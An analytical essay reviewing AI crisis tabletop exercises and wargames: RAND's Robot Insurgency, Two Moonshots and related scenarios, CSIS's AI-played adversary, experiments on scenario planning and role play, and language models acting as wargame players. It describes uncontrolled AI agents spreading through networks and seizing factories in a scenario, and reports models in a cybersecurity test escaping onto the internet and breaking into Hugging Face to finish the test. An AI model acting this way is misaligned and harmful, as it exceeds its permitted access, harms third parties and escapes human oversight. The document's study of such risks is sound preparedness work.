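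*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It lasts two hours and involves 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. In most of the published exercises, they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. The session runs as follows.

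1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions.
2. A facilitator, playing the national security adviser, leads a discussion of goals and of options that the players' imaginary staff have drafted. The players recommend a course of action to the president.
3. In the second turn, the expert describes how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the players decide again.
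4. The players look back at their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

A notetaker records the questions that the players' decisions depended on, and the capabilities and playbooks (written response plans) they wished they had. RAND analysts then compare notes from several sessions and publish an after-action report.

In Intelligence Rising, a team needed research effort and luck to reach a new level of AI, whereas in a Day After exercise the designers announce that the break has happened. The exercise can therefore test how people respond, but it gives no evidence about how likely the break is or when it might come. It also loses little of its value if a forecast of AI progress turns out to be wrong. Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 and early 2026, and officials can still learn from it now that those dates have passed, because nobody presented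 them as a prediction. Assumption-based planning similarly ends with planners treating the failure of an assumption as certain.

RAND's exercises start with a crisis because Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI are potentially so large, and so uncertain in form, that the US government probably can't deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and incidents that demand a response. They may well be right, but players can learn little about prevention from an exercise that begins after prevention has failed. Only some groups discuss what they could have done earlier, and they do so at the end of a two-hour session.

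The designers also set the crisis in the near future, normally 12 to 18 months ahead, and tell players to assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today. This saves a long briefing, but it means that the attackers get new AI and the defenders don't. A real jump in capability would probably improve both attack and defence, so a list of vulnerable systems drawn from such an exercise could go out of date sooner than the questions the players asked.

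### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to consider whether to take military action against states that may be involved and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage.

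All four groups asked who was responsible, and their preferred response depended on the answer. If China was behind the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped control, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

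An invented set of payoffs shows what this uncertainty costs. It leaves out the terrorists and gives officials three options.

| Response | If China did it | If an uncontrolled AI did it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 10 | −20 | 30 |
| Work with China | −5 | 10 | 15 |
| Protect networks and wait for evidence | 4 | 4 | 6 |

With these figures, mobilising has the best expected result only if officials are more than 80% sure that China is responsible, and working with China is best only if they are less than 40% sure. Between those thresholds, protecting their networks and waiting is best. At 60%, waiting would be worth 4, but knowing the culprit for certain would let them score 10 whether or not China was responsible, so rapid attribution would more than double the value of their response.

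The players found the middle option themselves by listing steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They called these "no-regret" responses, which is a slight overstatement, because the cautious option in the table has a regret of 6 in both cases, and isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that depends on it. The players partly recognised this, since they also asked for estimates of the side effects of emergency measures.

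In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and that nobody controlled them. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. All four groups now wanted to work with other countries, including China, and to strike back at the agents, but they didn't know how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Players in two groups disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy robots that might be dangerous. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck machines needed for the recovery.

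Real attribution may be more complicated than choosing between China, terrorists and an uncontrolled AI. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker from China allegedly stole data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker used AI models developed in China, then asked an American tool, Claude Code, for help finding places to sell the data. Investigators who knew the attacker's location and which models were used would still not know whether a government was involved or who should be held responsible.

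An AI system acting without instructions may be easier to identify if its developer discloses what happened. In July 2026, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI revealed that models taking a cybersecurity test had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to complete the test. The players in Robot Insurgency had no developer to explain what had happened. A variant with a developer that knows what happened but hesitates to disclose it would test a different weakness.

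### Different breaks, similar requests

RAND has used the same format for very different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers biological weapons and draws on 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the format's use in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

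| Exercise | Sessions | The break | What decisions depended on | What players asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Uncontrolled AI agents attack infrastructure | Who was responsible | Attribution, fast analysis of AI models, backup systems, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year; then an American company says it has AGI and wants government support | Whether the claims were true, and whether the first to build AGI would keep its lead | Ways to check technical claims, a framework for working with companies |
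| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic; states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Whether AI had transformed the threat or only added to it | Biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of who has the technology |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminals exploit a government-backed model; then an equally capable open-weight rival appears | When the attacks became a national crisis | Agreed thresholds, independent testing, more information from developers |

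The European exercise changes the situation halfway through. In the first turn, officials have some power over the developer because the state has backed and funded it, although using that power means admitting a mistake. In the second turn, anyone can download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the government's influence over one company no longer helps much.

In Two Moonshots, the players couldn't be sure that capabilities had changed suddenly, because they had only a Chinese timetable and an American company's claim. How they defined AGI affected how much time they thought they had. Those who expected whoever built it first to gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. More time would not have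 settled this disagreement, although a reliable test of the company's system might have narrowed it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two further scenarios about the economy, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", and included players from companies and civil society as well as government. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The paper's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

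Despite these differences, players made some of the same requests. Before acting, they wanted to verify the source of an attack, a company's claim or the danger of a model. They wanted technical experts, independent of the developer, who could do this quickly, and they wanted plans written before the crisis. Girven, introducing the series for RAND's AGI team, lists much the same needs for Two Moonshots and adds the ability to act on short timescales. If a need arises regardless of the break, meeting it looks like a robust option.

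### Whether the format produces the findings

Much of this agreement could come from the method. Notetakers look for missing information, capabilities and playbooks, so every after-action report will report gaps in all three. They also record needs that a discussion only implies, so their own views can shape the record. People given two hours and no preparation to handle a catastrophe would probably ask for a prepared plan even if the crisis were a flood and had nothing to do with AI.

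The scenarios also create some of the needs. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the designers withhold the attacker's identity and then ask how to respond to that uncertainty. Two Moonshots gives players a technical claim without the evidence needed to judge it. It is therefore unsurprising that these groups wanted attribution and verification. Their plans for using the answers are more informative, because the designers did not supply the conflict between mobilising against China and seeking its help.

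The Robot Insurgency report lists seven capabilities and five playbooks, but the groups, unlike players in Intelligence Rising, did not have to choose among them. RAND could give each group enough money for only three of the twelve items and see which ones it chose.

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a RAND study outside the Day After series, also recommends more AI expertise in government and stronger critical infrastructure. This is only a partial check, because RAND produced both the study and the series. A better check would be to run the same exercise with a cyberattack that involves no AI. Any request that came up just as often would be a general need of governments in a crisis. It could still be worth meeting, but it would not show that advanced AI requires something new.

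The details are harder to attribute to the format. Players put biological surveillance first only in Viral Uplift, and the European officials prioritised agreed thresholds because they had spent much of their time debating whether they were in a crisis. RAND also plans a test that could show which of the requested capabilities would be useful. In future sessions of Robot Insurgency, some players may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or may start with infrastructure that the government has already strengthened. If their decisions were no better, the missing capability would not have been the main problem. RAND may also ask players to criticise a finished playbook, which is a more demanding test than asking whether they would like one.

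### An adversary who can choose

In a Day After exercise, the adversary follows a script. The AI agents in Robot Insurgency have spread worldwide by the second turn, whatever the players recommended in the first. This makes sessions easier to compare, but players don't see their weak plans fail. All four groups proposed responses that needed large-scale coordination with companies, allies and the public. Players in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed for this coordination. A person playing the agents could have shut down those networks and made every group deal with the loss.

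Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best-known example of what a red team can find when it is free to choose its own tactics. The US military spent about $250 million on the exercise, which combined real troops with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team, which played a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf. He avoided American electronic surveillance by sending orders by motorcycle courier. He then struck first, with missiles and swarms of small boats, and sank 16 American warships in the simulation.

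The organisers restored the fleet and continued. Restarting was reasonable, because thousands of real troops were available for only a few weeks and had other operations to practise. But the organisers also restricted the red team, telling it, for example, to switch on radars where American forces could destroy them and not to attack some of the aircraft carrying troops. Van Riper gave up command of the red team in protest. The military later acknowledged in its final report that these limits had, in effect, scripted an American victory.

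The second half of the exercise could still train troops, but it could no longer show that the new methods of fighting worked. The first attack exposed an assumption that the enemy would wait to be attacked and would use communications that the Americans could intercept. It did not prove that a real enemy would win, because simulated boats and missiles may perform better than real ones. Organisers of AI exercises can restart as often as they like if they report the first result alongside the later ones and list each time they overruled the red team.

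#### An AI playing the enemy

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise with a more active opponent than RAND's. Members of two US House committees played the American side in a simulated 2027 crisis over Taiwan. Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

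In the first move, the American team spread its defences, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. In the second, the Americans protected the main transport hubs, so the agent kept attacking ports but also attacked the commercial software and services that connect shippers, terminals and the military. In the third, it attacked undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, corrupting the information behind American decisions instead of stopping the ships directly.

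CSIS concludes that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, but the game's rules may explain much of the agent's behaviour. If each side has 20 tokens to place across ten targets, a defender who puts two on each loses any target where the attacker puts five, so the attacker can win four. The defender would need 18 tokens on each target, or 180 in total, to be safe everywhere against an attacker who could put all 20 in one place. Almost any competent attacker, Chinese or not, would concentrate on weak points if it saw the defences first. CSIS's first recommendation is for Congress to fund more exercises with AI agents, so it also supports the method it tested.

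The weakness Red Kraken found is still worth checking. The American team left logistics software undefended, and officials can find out whether the real software is as exposed without knowing how well the agent imitates China. The exercise also involved people who write laws, which gives them a chance to see how a clever opponent might get around one.

An exercise can describe an adaptive enemy without including an opponent that adapts. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that the US Army had gathered Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies for an exercise set in 2027. In the scenario, an adversary's AI launched repeated waves of attacks and adjusted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than a human could keep up. The Army's principal cyber adviser asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, with more risk acceptable in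 wartime. Participants can raise that question in a discussion, but to learn how much human approval slows the response, the Army would need an opponent that keeps attacking while people deliberate.

### When companies run the exercise

Governments need companies to take part in these exercises because the companies own the models and most of the networks. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two tabletop exercises with industry on AI security incidents and used them to write a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. This was a narrower task than managing a worldwide loss of control, and officials and companies could compare the result with their actual procedures.

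AI companies also prepare on their own. In October 2026, Curi reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

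The event is much like the one in Robot Insurgency, but the companies are planning for the political response. Their planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move fast to shut AI down but run into obstacles, including open-weight models that nobody can recall and an economy that depends on building AI infrastructure. According to Curi, the planning involves red-teaming but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that companies can shape the laws that follow a disaster. This is ordinary corporate preparation and may produce better-informed laws, but it does less to show whether a company could help stop the attack.

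The European officials who worked with Shamir and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them. An exercise would test both sides' plans if real company staff played the developer and had to decide hour by hour what to disclose. A company that had prepared mainly for the political aftermath might discover that no one was authorised to send its test results to a government.

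### How much a few sessions can establish

RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the two economic scenarios cover 46 sessions in total, but few for each kind of crisis. A concern that only half of all possible groups would raise still has about a 6% chance of appearing in all four Robot Insurgency sessions. An unusual idea that one group in ten would think of has a 34% chance of coming up in four sessions, compared with 94% in 26. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and options as it learned, so the four groups did not play exactly the same game.

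Who attends matters at least as much. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in four sessions of Robot Insurgency, 11 of them in a single session. The other players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. In one session, nine junior analysts and two senior ones played the president's top advisers alongside a single government staff member. Such a group may have good ideas, but its decisions can't show how a cabinet would behave.

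RAND chose the officials for their connection to the subject, starting with people whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest, and people suggested by invitees and RAND's own experts. This is a sensible way to get an informed discussion, but it also selects people who already take the danger seriously. A group's agreement that the government should prepare is therefore weak evidence that officials in general would agree.

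The two-hour format can reach many groups but leaves little time to test an answer. The exercise that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe, run by Canada's Privy Council Office and CIGI, lasted a full day and split participants into smaller groups. Longer sessions are harder for senior people to attend, so two hours may be best used to find questions that staff then investigate for weeks.

The after-action reports record what players thought they needed, but RAND has not measured whether playing made anyone better at handling a crisis. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. Researchers could test whether the exercises improve preparedness by putting players and non-players through the same unfamiliar emergency, with judges who do not know who had played.

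## Controlled experiments on scenarios, role play and wargames

Psychologists and management researchers have run many experiments in which they give some people a scenario, a role or a game, treat a similar group differently, and compare the two groups' decisions or predictions. RAND's exercises lack this kind of comparison. Almost none of the experiments concern advanced AI. There seems to be no published experiment that compares people who read an AI scenario, or played a game about AI take-off, with similar people who did neither, so planners have to rely on studies of pay disputes, freight investments and hypothetical wars.

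### What scenarios do to people's estimates

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains an unknown figure, the true figure falls outside it far more often than one time in ten. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) examined whether scenarios reduce this overconfidence. Business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities before and after working with scenarios, and the later ranges were generally wider. An AI planner might similarly widen a forecast from "doubling every five to six months" to "doubling every three to eight months". A wider range is an improvement only if it contains the truth more often and is still narrow enough to use.

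*Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) compared scenario planning with conventional strategic planning among 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as losses instead of gains. It also improved the quality of the students' decisions. "Quality" here refers to how the students made their decisions, because the exercise had no later outcomes to judge them by.

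Professionals may react differently from students. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, worked with specialists who were assessing investments in freight transport. Using scenarios did not consistently make the specialists less sure of themselves, although the work with students suggested it might. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell according to how it fared in the scenario they read, and those who used several scenarios came to prefer more flexible options. An official who reads only a take-off scenario will therefore probably prefer options that work in a take-off, and should read at least one other scenario before deciding.

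Other experiments show scenarios making judgement worse. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe questioning 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet adding the invasion as a cause more than tripled the average estimate (a geometric mean), from 0.14% to 0.47%.

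Tetlock found something similar in *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts assigned probabilities to sets of political futures that covered every possibility without overlapping, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the experts imagined in detail how each future might come about, their totals rose above 100%. The exercise did the most harm to the open-minded experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who were usually the better forecasters. They could easily imagine a route to almost any outcome, and imagining it made the outcome seem more likely.

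#### Why both sets of results can be true

Imagining how something could happen makes it seem more probable, which can explain both kinds of result. The effect depends on where people start. Their ranges for a single quantity are usually too narrow, so widening them tends to help. But the probabilities for a full set of futures already add up to 100%, so raising every one takes the total above 100%.

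Suppose an official gives slow progress a probability of 30%, continued progress 60% and a take-off 10%. After reading a vivid story about each, the official revises the figures to 40%, 65% and 30%, which add up to 135%. Dividing each by the total gives 30%, 48% and 22%. The probability of a take-off has more than doubled, although the stories contained no new evidence. The change is a correction if the official had been neglecting take-off, but a new error if 10% was a sound estimate, and the official can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

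Scenarios can also improve decisions while making probability estimates worse, because even an improbable story can prompt useful preparation. The experiments therefore support using scenarios to find options and widen ranges, but they are also a reason to collect probability estimates before anyone reads the stories. The planning team can then ask anyone who changes an estimate what evidence justified the change.

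### Acting out a conflict to predict it

Role play has the most direct evidence of accuracy, because experimenters have tested it on real disputes with known outcomes. In the late 1990s, Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, wanted to know how firms would behave in a newly competitive market. Its executives played the managers of the rival generators, but their actions in the simulation differed so much from what they believed would happen that they ignored the results. A manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

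Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells that story and then reports a proper comparison, based partly on data that forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong and colleagues had collected. It used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Everyone read a description of the conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. One group, mostly students, used unaided judgement. A second group was made up of 21 game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice. A third group, also mostly students, played the people in the dispute and negotiated, typically for up to an hour, and their agreement counted as the forecast.

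| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand financial support from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposes a distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company considers new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's board decides the future of a disputed drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
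| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average share of correct forecasts | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The game theorists had a median of about six years' experience, knew that Green would publish their names, and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Those who had more experience or spent more time were no more accurate. Most of them expected the steel company to buy no new plants, but it bought two.

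They did best on the drug company, the only conflict in which one side was absent. The role-players all played members of the same board, and nobody spoke for consumers. Armstrong excluded that case in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a commentary on the study. In the cases where people with conflicting roles dealt with each other, game theorists were right 28% of the time and role-players 61%. Armstrong is hardly neutral about role play, but the exclusion makes sense if the method works because opponents push back.

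#### How much six conflicts can show

The 158 role-play forecasts cover only six conflicts, so they amount to fewer than 158 independent tests. Having more groups act out the nurses' strike can't show how role play would do on another kind of dispute. Role play beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts, which would happen by luck one time in 64 if the methods were equally good. It beat the game theorists in five of the six, and a result at least that good would happen by luck about one time in nine.

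*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), a follow-up study, strengthened the evidence for role play. It covered eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Role-players were right in 62% of 105 forecasts, game theorists in 31% of 102, and students using unaided judgement in 32% of 357, so the game theorists no longer had their earlier small lead over the students.

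Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tests structured analogies, a method in which experts list similar past conflicts and use their outcomes to make a forecast. This method was right 45% of the time, and role play again did better, at 62%. The thesis also found that expertise did not seem to affect accuracy, which partly answers the worry about junior analysts playing cabinet members in RAND's exercises. But students, who know what it is like to want more money or dislike a boss, may have no similar sense of what a head of government fears.

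In the nine conflicts used in *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), nearly all the benefit of role play came from dealing with another person who wanted something else, and little came from just considering the other side. When people thought about how each party would see the situation but didn't act it out, novices were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, 31%, against 28% for guessing. When novices took the roles and interacted, their decisions were right 60% of the time.

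This result is a problem for narrative forecasts, because an author who asks what Beijing would do next, and then how Washington would reply, is role thinking. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* may have supplied some of the interaction that role thinking lacks. A cheaper method would be to have several small groups act out each of the three or four decisions that most affect the story before the author chooses an outcome. Green estimates that an experienced person needs about a week to write a good description of a conflict, and that ten role-play forecasts then cost about as much as ten hours of experts' time.

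#### The missing kind of conflict

Green points out that none of the six original conflicts involved a new competitor. The parties were familiar, such as unions, boards and governments, and they wanted familiar things. The experiments tested nothing like a dispute in which one party is an AI system, or in which a laboratory suddenly has more power than the state that regulates it.

Participants also picked from a list of possible decisions that included the right one. Only someone who already knows the outcome can write such a list, so nobody can write one for a crisis in 2028. A team could ask role-players to act without a list and have other people sort the decisions into types afterwards. Accuracy would probably fall, and it would be useful to know by how much. The team could also test cases with new actors directly, using past conflicts in which a newcomer upset an established order,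 such as the arrival of low-cost airlines.

### Turning wargames into experiments

An experimental wargame gives many groups the same situation, randomly varies one condition, and compares what the groups do. This can show what caused a result, which an ordinary wargame can't do because the players, the facilitator and the course of events all change from one session to the next. In *Next-Generation Wargames*, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018) proposed running such experiments at scale. In their game, SIGNAL, three players run rival countries. Because it is played online, researchers can collect far more games than they could in person. They can also change which nuclear weapons the countries have.

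Comparing groups also reduces the harm from the game's own distortions. If the rules make everyone too aggressive, they do so in both groups, and the difference between the groups may still be informative unless the distortion affects one condition more than the other. The absolute numbers remain as unreliable as in any other game.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used this design with 580 players. Each team faced a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable to such an attack, some were in both positions and some in neither. The games suggested that worry about losing control of nuclear weapons creates no immediate incentive to use them early, contrary to a common fear. Teams with the cyber weapon were the greater danger, because confidence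 in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams sometimes handed launch authority to subordinates or considered automation, either of which could cause an accident.

That experiment is the best model for a study of sudden change in AI, because it separated the effect of having a new capability from the effect of fearing a rival's. A similar game could give some teams an AI system far ahead of its rivals, tell others that a rival has one, do both for a third group, and do neither for a fourth. Designers of games like Intelligence Rising have assumed that racing gets worse when a rival is close behind. The new game would test whether fear of a rival's system or confidence in one's own worsens racing more.

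#### The nearest experiment about AI

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a test, although its main purpose was to compare people with language models. The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the president of the United States in a crisis near Taiwan, set in 2026, with a new AI-enabled weapon available. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew knew how to use it. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and China either escalated or tried to keep things as they were.

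Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on the human teams' decisions, but China's behaviour did. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because the design allowed only about 24 teams on each side of the comparison. If half the teams normally choose some action, that share would have to change by roughly 35 percentage points before a standard test reliably detected the difference. The result is therefore only weak evidence that officials pay little attention to how reliable an AI weapon is.

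League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that most games described as analytic have too few runs, too few controls and no proper account of error. They say the main reason is money, since human players are expensive and differ in background, mood and fatigue. They propose combining experimental wargames with AI players, which can repeat a game as often as researchers like.

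### Language models in the players' seats

A language model can now do almost every job in a text-based game. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a free program that can write the starting situation, play the participants, decide the effects of their moves and answer questions about the result. People can take over any of these jobs, for example by playing against a model or leading a team of model advisers.

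In each round, every model player receives the history of the game and a description of its character, then generates a plan. Another model, the referee, combines the plans into a story of what happens next. The developers found that they could produce outside events, such as riots, by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the referee's instructions. They ran a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card, whereas a small group of people might need twenty minutes or more.

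They also simulated a crisis between two invented countries, with 20 runs for each of three pairs of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, four with one dove and one hawk, and 14 with two hawks. Chance could explain the difference between one and four, but not the difference between one and 14. However, the instructions told each hawk to pursue its national goal even if this required starting a war. The experiment shows that the program follows its instructions, which it must do to be useful, but it shows very little about what makes real leaders fight.

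#### How models and experts differed

Lamparth and colleagues made a more demanding comparison by having experts and models play the same game. They tested three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Each model wrote a six-person team's entire discussion, then chose from the 21 available actions.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as the experts chose them | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive first move | Aggressive in move two after a de-escalatory first move |
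|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

An action counted as a match if the test found no significant difference, a generous standard with so few human teams. Even so, the two more capable models matched the experts on only about half the actions. The oldest and weakest model had the most matches, but was also more likely than the others to fire at Chinese ships. Counting matches gives opening fire the same weight as gathering intelligence. GPT-3.5 fired more often when the researchers included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation.

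The discussions were also unrealistic. The simulated experts made short statements and almost always agreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the models to debate did not fix this. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices. The simulated players' backgrounds made no measurable difference, even when every member of a team was a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath".

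Hogan and Brennen present the effect of their doves and hawks as a contrast with that last result, but the two findings may be compatible. In Snow Globe, each leader had a separate prompt containing a goal, while the pacifists and sociopaths were descriptions of temperament inside a conversation that a single model wrote. Models may respond strongly to a player's goal and only weakly to the player's temperament. A game about AI policy needs both goals and temperaments, since two presidents with the same goal can behave very differently.

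#### Model adversaries and assistants

Later trials give this reading some support. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced a version of ChatGPT playing Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the model had to make one national decision in each of five turns. It invented a legal justification with no real basis, which still divided the allies over how to answer it. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coastguard ships, a complaint to the United Nations, a ban on oil exports and staged media footage.

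Experts on Russia nevertheless found the model too logical and measured. It made no nuclear threats and no gestures driven by pride, and it once proposed an environmental conference with no visible purpose. The designers partly caused this, because their scoring system penalised escalation and they gave the model no information about President Putin's temperament. The study had no human red team for comparison, so it can't show whether the model played Russia worse than an available officer would have.

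Models can also assist human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel held with six people, each with an AI adviser. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey (presumably three out of four, since there were only six players) said their adviser had suggested a course of action they had not considered. In an earlier trial, advisers meant to have different personalities had behaved much alike. In tests, a small model drifted towards diplomacy even when its character should have wanted something else, which would narrow a game without anybody noticing.

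### Why the same crisis ends differently

If model players stand in for people, their behaviour should not depend on incidental features of the game. The record so far is poor. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries and found arms races and escalation that were hard to predict. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) had leading models act as heads of nuclear powers who could remember earlier betrayals and signal one intention while acting on another. According to League and Dawson, tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of those simulations.

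League and Dawson expected the same result but did not find it. In their first crisis, two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, though they held nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side new tactical weapons did not lead to war either. When the designers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the model's character. They don't claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and their game, unlike Payne's, let players write their own moves.

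Two other researchers, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame the models' training text, which contains a great deal about deterrence and coercion and much less about calming a crisis. A fair test of the two explanations would run the same models with and without an aggressive objective, and give the same objective to models trained on different text. If objectives drive the result, a designer who tells the players in a simulated AI race to "win" has largely determined the outcome.

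Such tests are easier to run with models than with people, because no human group could play the same rounds repeatedly without remembering them. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixed nine rounds of a worsening crisis and asked each model to make just the tenth decision, varying only the language of the prompt. The full title, which advises asking in Japanese, suggests that language made a difference. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which recommendations varied widely between models and with the country the model was advising. An agency that ran one model, in English, with one set of instructions would see none of this variation.

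### The case against using the results

Some critics think more testing would not resolve the main problem with all-model games. Panda and Reddie (War on the Rocks, 2026) say that treating these games as wargaming is a "category error", because a wargame is a way to study how people think under strategic pressure. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that human players bring grudges, forget things and care about survival, and that professional designers learn more from the process of a game than from its ending. Both objections are strong when the goal is to predict what a cabinet would do, but weaker when a model is only used to find flaws in a plan, because officials can check a flaw without believing that the model thinks like a person. If AI systems come to advise real governments, a realistic game should also include how those systems behave in a crisis.

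Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, were more hopeful about the technology. They reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames, sorted them by how much creative freedom players and referees had, and argued that models were rapidly approaching expert human ability in strategic planning. They also called for more safety research because military organisations had already begun to use models in open-ended games.

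A year later, the lead author took a harder line in *Position* (Matlin, 2026), written with Mark Riedl. The paper argues that no game using language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use, with evidence that an outsider can examine. Passing ordinary benchmarks would not be enough. Until such a case exists, the paper proposes using open-ended games to test the AI systems that might influence decisions, and not to learn about the world.

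The central worry is that a model's output determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. In a human game, players can argue with a referee who is wrong. If one model plays every country and also referees, a mistaken assumption about how blockades work will affect the plan, its success and the lesson in the final report, with nobody present to object.

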